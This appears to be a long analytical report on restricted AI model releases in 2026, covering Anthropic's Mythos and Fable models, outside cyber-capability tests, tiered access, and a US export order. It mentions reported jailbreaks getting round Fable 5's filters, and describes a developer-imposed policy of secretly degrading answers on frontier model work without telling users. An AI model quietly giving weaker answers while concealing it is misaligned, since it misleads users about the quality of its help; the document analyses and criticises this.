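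In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download and run them, and developers can read their raw reasoning. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, which either concern about misuse or a wish to protect its best products could explain.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic feared that models like this would make cyberattacks far more frequent and destructive, and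 that other AI developers would soon have them.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The participants were to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

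Anthropic also said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely. It did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks. Because those rules had not required Anthropic to withhold the model, they gave outsiders no threshold for judging when it should stop withholding it.

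### What outside tests found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, carried out the best outside check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the first of which required the model to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

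The second was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems.

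The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had a few weeks earlier.

The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

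*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

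Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. These doubts are consistent with *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, in which Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

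The tests showed that the danger was real, at least for badly defended networks. They can't establish why Anthropic limited access, because the model would have scored the same whether or not the company had enough chips to offer it widely.

### Chips, publicity and customers

Many people suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Claude Mythos to everyone. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, a Bloomberg column (Lee, 2026), reported in May that this accusation was growing louder as the company struggled with reliability, and that Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reported that OpenAI had told investors the cause was a lack of computing power, but OpenAI is a competitor. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article, the security expert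 Bruce Schneier said Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might not have the capacity to share Mythos more widely.

Anthropic later gave the theory some support. Gizmodo reported that when the company released a public model of the same class in June, it said it would make that model a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 model releases, also lists computing constraints among the causes of some past delays.

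But a shortage of chips doesn't explain the form of the restriction. In April Anthropic chose partners because of the software they maintained and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. In June it dealt with limited capacity by planning to charge for heavy use, which is the ordinary way to ration something scarce. Scarcity may well have made the April decision easier or made the restriction last longer.

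A second theory is that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that critics compared the case with GPT-2, but calls the marketing and computing theories speculation. Some people with no model to sell took the danger seriously. The software developer Simon Willison thought it might justify a huge investment in preparing for the coming wave of vulnerabilities. The publicity was certainly valuable to Anthropic, but that doesn't show the warning was insincere.

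Other commercial benefits could also explain a restricted release. Limiting a model to approved customers makes it harder to distill, and AIChief, a site that covers AI products, notes that selective release also helps a developer differentiate its business offering. Partners gain a selling point over their rivals because they can call their software "Mythos-vetted", in AI Directory's phrase.

Anthropic's choice of partners fits the safety explanation reasonably well. It gave access to Google and Microsoft, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. Both also develop AI models, and a company trying to hide its best model from competitors would not have started with them.

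### How the restriction loosened

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model in two forms. Fable 5 has filters that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of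 trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

The one-week gap has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have lowered its standard to sell the model. Or it may have solved an easier problem than the one it described on 2 June, when it said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. A filter that turns away many harmless questions is much easier to build than one that recognises an attacker, and Fable 5's filters gave up much of the precision. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they flagged requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which Fable 5 then refused or passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

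Whether the filters were strong enough is disputed. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified but says that somebody apparently got around Fable 5's filters soon after the release. That month, a US government order also took both models offline temporarily.

WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, reported that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 software flaws disclosed to them by 22 May. Anthropic had said in April that the release depended on the filters, and the June release makes sense only if that was the condition, because most of the flaws were still unpatched.

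Anthropic named a condition in advance and loosened the restriction when it said it had met that condition, which counts against drift. The restriction changed with the safeguards, or at least with Anthropic's opinion of them, whereas the American chip controls changed with trade negotiations. But Anthropic had set the condition, built the filters and judged whether they were good enough, so a company that no longer wanted to forgo sales could have followed the same timetable.

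### Selling vetted access

The unfiltered model is still restricted, but many more people can now apply to use it. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals three levels of access, and moved Project Glasswing's members into one of them. A similar programme covers life scientists. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the latest version to vetted organisations at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

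Schemes usually called trusted access give approved users capabilities that a company withholds from everyone else. OpenAI has one for cybersecurity. These schemes make a restriction less crude, because a hospital's security team can get help that an unapproved user can't. They also make the restriction part of a product, since Anthropic both decides what the public version will refuse and sells the version that refuses less.

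A company in that position has a reason to keep its public filters broad, since professionals who are blocked may apply for the unfiltered model. There is little sign so far that Anthropic has exploited this. *Behold Mythos!* gives one price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic wasn't charging extra for the unfiltered form at launch. Broad filters also annoy ordinary customers, who can switch to a competitor.

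Other details are less reassuring. Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic decides whether its competitors may use the same model. Two large competitors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. For now, though, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a zero-retention agreement can keep it, an exception that benefits established customers and is hard to explain by the model's danger.

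*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have. The answers would help show whether a developer is screening for safety or selecting customers. If Anthropic published how many applicants it refused and why, outsiders could check whether it turned away small firms or competitors more often than their risk justified.

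In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, Anthropic's vetting would do little to keep such capabilities from attackers, much as withholding GPT-2 achieved little by the autumn of 2019. Anthropic would then have to drop the vetting or find another reason to keep it.

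## Claude Fable 5's limits on helping others build AI models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that the model would give weaker help to people building frontier models and would not tell them it was doing so. Anthropic described this as a safety measure. The limit also hindered anyone who might use Claude to build a competitor. Within two days, Anthropic apologised for the secrecy and made the limit visible, but kept it in place.

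### The hidden limit

Anthropic's other new safeguards were visible to users, who saw a notice when Fable 5 passed a question about hacking or biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier model development differently. Section 1.5 of the system card gave three examples of this work: building the pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips, and designing the chips themselves. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answers. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the prompt before the model processed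 it, by applying a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because so few organisations train frontier models that a limit affecting all of them would still affect only a tiny share of traffic.

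A biologist who sees the fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or try another company's model, but an engineer who gets a poor answer about training infrastructure can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reported a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models on graphics chips. That work was not among Anthropic's three examples. It might have triggered the safeguard by mistake, or the model might have been bad at it, and SemiAnalysis had no way to find out.

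### What changed in two days

The outcry began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) notes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it centred on one paragraph in a 319-page document. Late on 10 June Anthropic backed down, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and published a revised system card the next day.

Anthropic kept most of the reasoning in the new section 1.5, including the three examples, the worry about speeding up AI development, and the admission that it is unsure how severe that risk is. It removed the hidden methods, the estimate of affected traffic, and a phrase that tied the limit to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It added an assurance that the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

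Under the revised policy, a flagged request in Claude's apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have set up a fallback. This visible version of the restriction had only just taken effect when the US government order of 12 June took Fable 5 offline.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's practical reason for hiding the limit. When a safeguard is visible, users can keep rewording a blocked request until one version gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said it had wanted to ship quickly with few false positives.

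This argument is sound as engineering, and it means the visible version may well affect more people than the hidden one would have. Anthropic's spokesperson warned Goldman to expect more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Fable 5's visible filters were crude in its first days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus.

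### Where the safety reason came from

Anthropic had given its reason before June. The system card refers to section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which discusses how the company might add to global risks even if its own models are safe. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build them faster, and those developers may not have "commensurate safeguards".

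The February report lists three ways this could happen:

- Other developers could distill Claude.
- They could learn from leaked secrets, or work out how Anthropic improved its models by studying them.
- Anthropic's commercial success could draw more money and more chips into the industry.

The dangers listed in the February report do not include a customer paying for Claude and having it write the code for a rival's training run. The June safeguard therefore addressed a related but different danger. This extension is reasonable, since a model that writes better code is more useful to every developer, careful or not. But Anthropic explained it with the phrase about models accelerating their own development, which it cut from the card two days later.

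The February report is also much less certain than a reader of the system card might expect. It says it isn't obvious whether faster AI development increases or reduces risk overall. Faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It may also mean that very advanced AI arrives before chips become so plentiful that progress could accelerate even more sharply. Anthropic was restricting its customers to reduce the risk from faster development, even though it had said it did not know whether faster development increases risk overall. Anthropic would presumably answer that speeding up *careless* developers is worse than speeding up developers in general, but the report does not make that argument in any detail.

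In Section 6.2 of the same report, Anthropic argues for its own place at the frontier. It says that a company with one of the best models can show that safety practices are affordable, advise governments with some authority, and direct AI toward beneficial uses. It adds that it doesn't think this position should be preserved no matter what. Still, if Anthropic's competitive position is good for safety, almost anything that protects that position can be described as a safety measure, which makes it very hard to separate safety aims from competitive ones.

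### The contract in the same paragraph

Both versions of section 1.5 mention that using Claude to develop competing models already violates Anthropic's terms of service. They add that enforcing the ban in software avoids helping the people most willing to break it.

Such bans are normal in the industry, and OpenAI's terms contain one. They protect a company's investment, and they apply to competitors regardless of how careful those competitors are. Anthropic's ban began as a commercial rule and later gained a safety justification and a means of enforcement, which is roughly the reverse of purpose drift.

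Anthropic is more direct about the commercial side in Section 7.6 of the card, on the model's possible welfare, where it calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the refusal category "frontier_llm" as competing-model development, restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms. If the notes are accurate, developers whose requests Anthropic blocked in June would have read that the restriction was contractual, although Anthropic justified it in the system card by citing global risk.

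Anthropic had evidence that some people ignore its terms, but that evidence supports Fable 5's separate classifier for distillation better than it supports the limit on model development. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distill it. Closing accounts does little against an organisation that can open thousands more, whereas a filter applies to every account.

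### The critics

Lambert, who builds open models, thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict hacking and biology and had done so consistently, though he found the filters annoying. He objected that Anthropic hid only the restriction that also protected its market position. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not just used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. Anthropic adopted that solution the next day.

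Lambert's broader objection still applies after the change. He thinks people outside the few leading companies need good tools to study and explain AI, and that limiting their work makes the technology less safe. He has a professional interest, as he says himself, but so do most people who know enough about training models to judge the policy.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried that the episode would damage the reputation of AI safety. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that safety concerns had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. That damage doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because developers who believe one safeguard is a trick will trust the others less, including filters that block help with biological weapons.

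Jeremy Howard, who leads the non-profit research group Fast AI, disputed the safety argument. He said Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while restricting others, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

Some critics objected to a broader limit than the one in Anthropic's policy. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that Fable 5 would turn "a bit dumb" on the AI part of research into Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples all concern the technical work of training large models, which a medical researcher would seldom need help with. But while the limit was hidden, Neyshabur could not have tested whether Anthropic was applying it only in cases like those.

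### The defence

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the restriction was fine but the secrecy was a serious mistake. He suspected the restriction was a little of both a safety measure and a competitive one, though some people would call it more competitive. Either way, he considered it legitimate not to want to help build competing products. He also pointed out that every AI company shapes its models' answers in ways users never see, for instance to keep them from being sexual or violent. Anyone who disliked Fable 5's limits could keep using Opus 4.8.

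He objected to the secrecy because it affected people the safeguard never touched. The hidden limit might alter only 0.03 per cent of queries, but it does far more damage if the users behind 3 per cent of queries start to wonder whether Anthropic has tampered with their answers. He would have preferred an openly announced downgrade, even if it affected ten times as many requests. He praised Anthropic for reversing so quickly and reported that Ball, too, thought the company had done the right thing once it understood the reaction.

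His point about existing hidden influences is weaker than it looks. A company that trains a model to avoid violent stories doesn't want it to write them for anybody. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to be excellent at AI research, and planned to make it worse at this only for particular requests from customers who were paying for the better version.

Willison welcomed the disclosure but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz's argument does not really counter his position, because a company can have a legitimate interest in a restriction that does the public more harm than good.

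### Why Anthropic's own use was exempt

The limit gets mixed results on the four questions from the start of the report. Anthropic recorded its purpose with a date, and that record is better than the ones behind most of the restrictions described so far. The critics could find the policy only because the company had written it down. But Anthropic did not state in the record what would have to change for it to lift the limit.

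The restriction only partly fits the stated danger. Anthropic says it fears developers whose safeguards are weaker than its own, but the classifier evaluates the request and can't assess the sender's safeguards, so a developer with excellent safety practices gets the same downgrade as one with none. Anthropic addresses this problem with verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity, but the introduction to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor, mentions none for people who build models.

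The protection is also modest, because flagged requests still go to a strong model, Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test of demanding programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7 per cent. A competitor whose request is flagged gets a substantially weaker model, but Anthropic is still selling it the model that, by this measure, was the best on the market a few weeks earlier.

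Anthropic is the most obvious beneficiary, since a rival that can't use Fable 5 to improve its training has to use something worse. The timing also drew attention, because Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release. The filing gave Anthropic unusually strong reasons that month to look hard to copy, though it doesn't show that the limit was written for investors.

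It is harder to explain why a company worried about the overall pace of AI development would limit everybody except itself. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the same model, extensively before its release, and the card gives examples of how they used it for research. By the February report's reasoning, Anthropic's own progress also speeds up the industry, because it attracts investment and shows competitors what is possible.

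Anthropic could reply that its work comes with its own safeguards and that staying at the frontier lets it do good. That position is coherent if one accepts that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but outsiders can't easily verify this. Howard's criticism is therefore fair up to a point. The policy doesn't slow AI development in general, and at most it changes who is ahead.

The card also reports that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. These conclusions are in some tension with the limits, because they could raise doubts about how much the model would help a competitor. But a model can fall well short of doubling a company's pace and still save an engineering team months, and weaker developers might gain more from it than Anthropic does.

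In June, the way the restriction was enforced changed because customers were angry. Neither the restriction nor the danger changed, so the episode does not show whether the restriction changes when the danger does.

None of this amounts to purpose drift. Anthropic stated the protective and commercial aims in the same paragraph from the first day, so this is a case of disclosed mixed motives. The commercial aim would be easier to rule out as the main one if Anthropic exempted a competitor that could demonstrate strong safeguards, because the safety argument supports that exemption and the commercial argument weighs strongly against it.

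### The limit in later models

The Fable 5.1 system card, dated 1 September, could mistakenly suggest that Anthropic had quietly dropped the limit on model development. In the summary and introduction, Anthropic mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted domains, and the contents page no longer lists a section on novel safeguards.

Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, current as of September 2026, lists frontier model development among the classifiers that can stop a request. The equivalent page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, names the same classifier. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category alongside "cyber" and "bio".

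The limit remains in all three later models and has spread to Opus. In June, Anthropic used Opus to handle the requests that Fable 5 would not, but by the autumn the newer Opus models had the classifier themselves. This would make sense if Anthropic ties the limit to capability, because each Opus model is better at AI research than the one before. It would also make sense if Anthropic simply wants to keep its better models away from competitors.

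According to Anthropic's help pages, a customer pays for a request even if a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development blocks it before Claude has produced any output. A request blocked for cybersecurity at the same stage is free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it makes the fewest mistakes in the three categories it charges for. Charging for blocked requests makes probing more expensive, but it also means that researchers pay when a classifier flags their requests by mistake.

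Anthropic has been more forthcoming about biology. In August it loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explained why the filter had been strict, named subjects it still restricted, such as virology and toxicology, and promised biologists a way to get access. Anthropic has given people who build models, who unlike biologists may be building competitors to Claude, no comparable account of what the classifier blocks or how they might be exempted.

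### Cutting off rivals without a safety argument

AI companies have also withheld models from competitors without citing safety. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News reports had said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

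The restriction hurt Windsurf's users, but its purpose was clear. It also ended once the reason for it was gone. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf that July, and Cognition said the product had full access to the latest Claude models again.

Three months after the Windsurf dispute, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell Claude, including China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. This time Anthropic gave security reasons. It said such companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Claude could end up serving an adversary's military. It added that they could use distillation to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies. Section 1.5 of the Fable 5 card also combines protection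 with competition.

Outsiders can at least check ownership, since a company knows who its shareholders are and can dispute Anthropic's count. But when the Fable 5 classifier flags an engineer's request, the engineer knows only the category and has to guess which part of the request triggered the flag.

In August 2026, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's on Windsurf. After SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, another programming tool, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI acted after a competitor had bought the company, whereas Anthropic cut off Windsurf when a purchase was only expected.

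Anthropic could have defended the Fable 5 limit as Kaplan defended the Windsurf decision, by saying that it doesn't want to help its competitors. Many people would have reluctantly accepted that argument, but it would not have justified everything the classifier does. Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of Windsurf's expected buyer, and OpenAI announced the Cursor cut-off because of Cursor's new owner. The Chinese-ownership rule also depends on who owns the customer. The Fable 5 classifier instead responds to the subject of a request, so it can also downgrade a university researcher who studies how large models are trained and will never sell one.

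## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

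The order lasted 18 days, so its purpose had little time to drift. The dispute is over whether the stated reason was the real one. Officials said they wanted to keep a dangerous capability from foreign military intelligence. Critics suspected this was a pretext, because the government had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the officials had given the company only verbal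 evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was behind the order and concluded that other public models could do what the report described.

Lutnick did state a general fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval. If so, officials changed their minds within days, possibly because they had learned something new.

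Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the ban on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but vetted users such as power companies don't need a filter to stop them from launching attacks. Fable 5 was a public model, so preventing attacks depended on its filter working.

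Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after that. The government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick announced that exports "of the Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not, because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that Anthropic was still choosing partners for it and coordinating with the government on adding more, including some abroad.

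Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to the Bureau of Industry and Security's new evaluation of "diversion risks." According to DW, he also wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fortune (2026) reported that he described the two weeks of talks in a post on X as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" here could mean better filters or a more cooperative company.

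### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the department had also used in 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers, often ahead of a public rule, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department also used, apparently for the first time, a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

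The letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd because the order applied to nearly every foreigner in the world and because Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic legal problem is that it isn't clear a company exports anything when its model answers a question. Export control rules treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to China. But the company has to *release* the technology to the engineer, and someone who uses Fable 5 gets an answer to a prompt without seeing the model's source code or weights.

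The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its earlier advice that selling computing power is not an export supports the same conclusion. The department could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can distill a model by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would work. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export.

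In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal authority plausible. He notes that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped somebody build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. On that theory the department could restrict dangerous answers, but it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners entirely, even for harmless tasks such as writing a cover letter. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

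Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such use.

### Who could check the order

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, even for a single shipment, but Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal sign-off.

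House members also sent a letter asking for the order's legal basis. At the hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

Courts are also a limited check. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how judges review them. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department had no power to issue it, but it can't bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary or badly explained. The meaning of "export" therefore matters more, since a challenger has few other arguments.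 The firm Legion Legaltech raised this issue, among others, when it sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

### The case for a real security concern

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a serious jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

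The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It also sells its own AI services, but a company that wanted to hurt Anthropic would more likely start by selling its stake.

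Anthropic's own warnings also support the government's case. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 would pose much the same danger Anthropic had described.

Anthropic denied that they could. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. It added that every developer's models are vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

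Many security experts agreed with Anthropic, and more than 80 signed an open letter against the order within two days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw any factual basis for the order. Such experts have some interest in the outcome because they want good tools for defending networks, but they are also the people best able to judge the threat.

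This criticism mostly shows that the order was excessive. It is weaker evidence that the order was insincere, since officials who had spent two months hearing about Mythos might well overreact to a report that someone had got past its filters. The order was badly designed even as a security measure because, as Rozenshtein observes, barring Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

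### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The suspicion of a grudge comes from an earlier dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Since 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

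On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

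The Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws in early March. Congress passed one of them in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, and the department's instructions at the time described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

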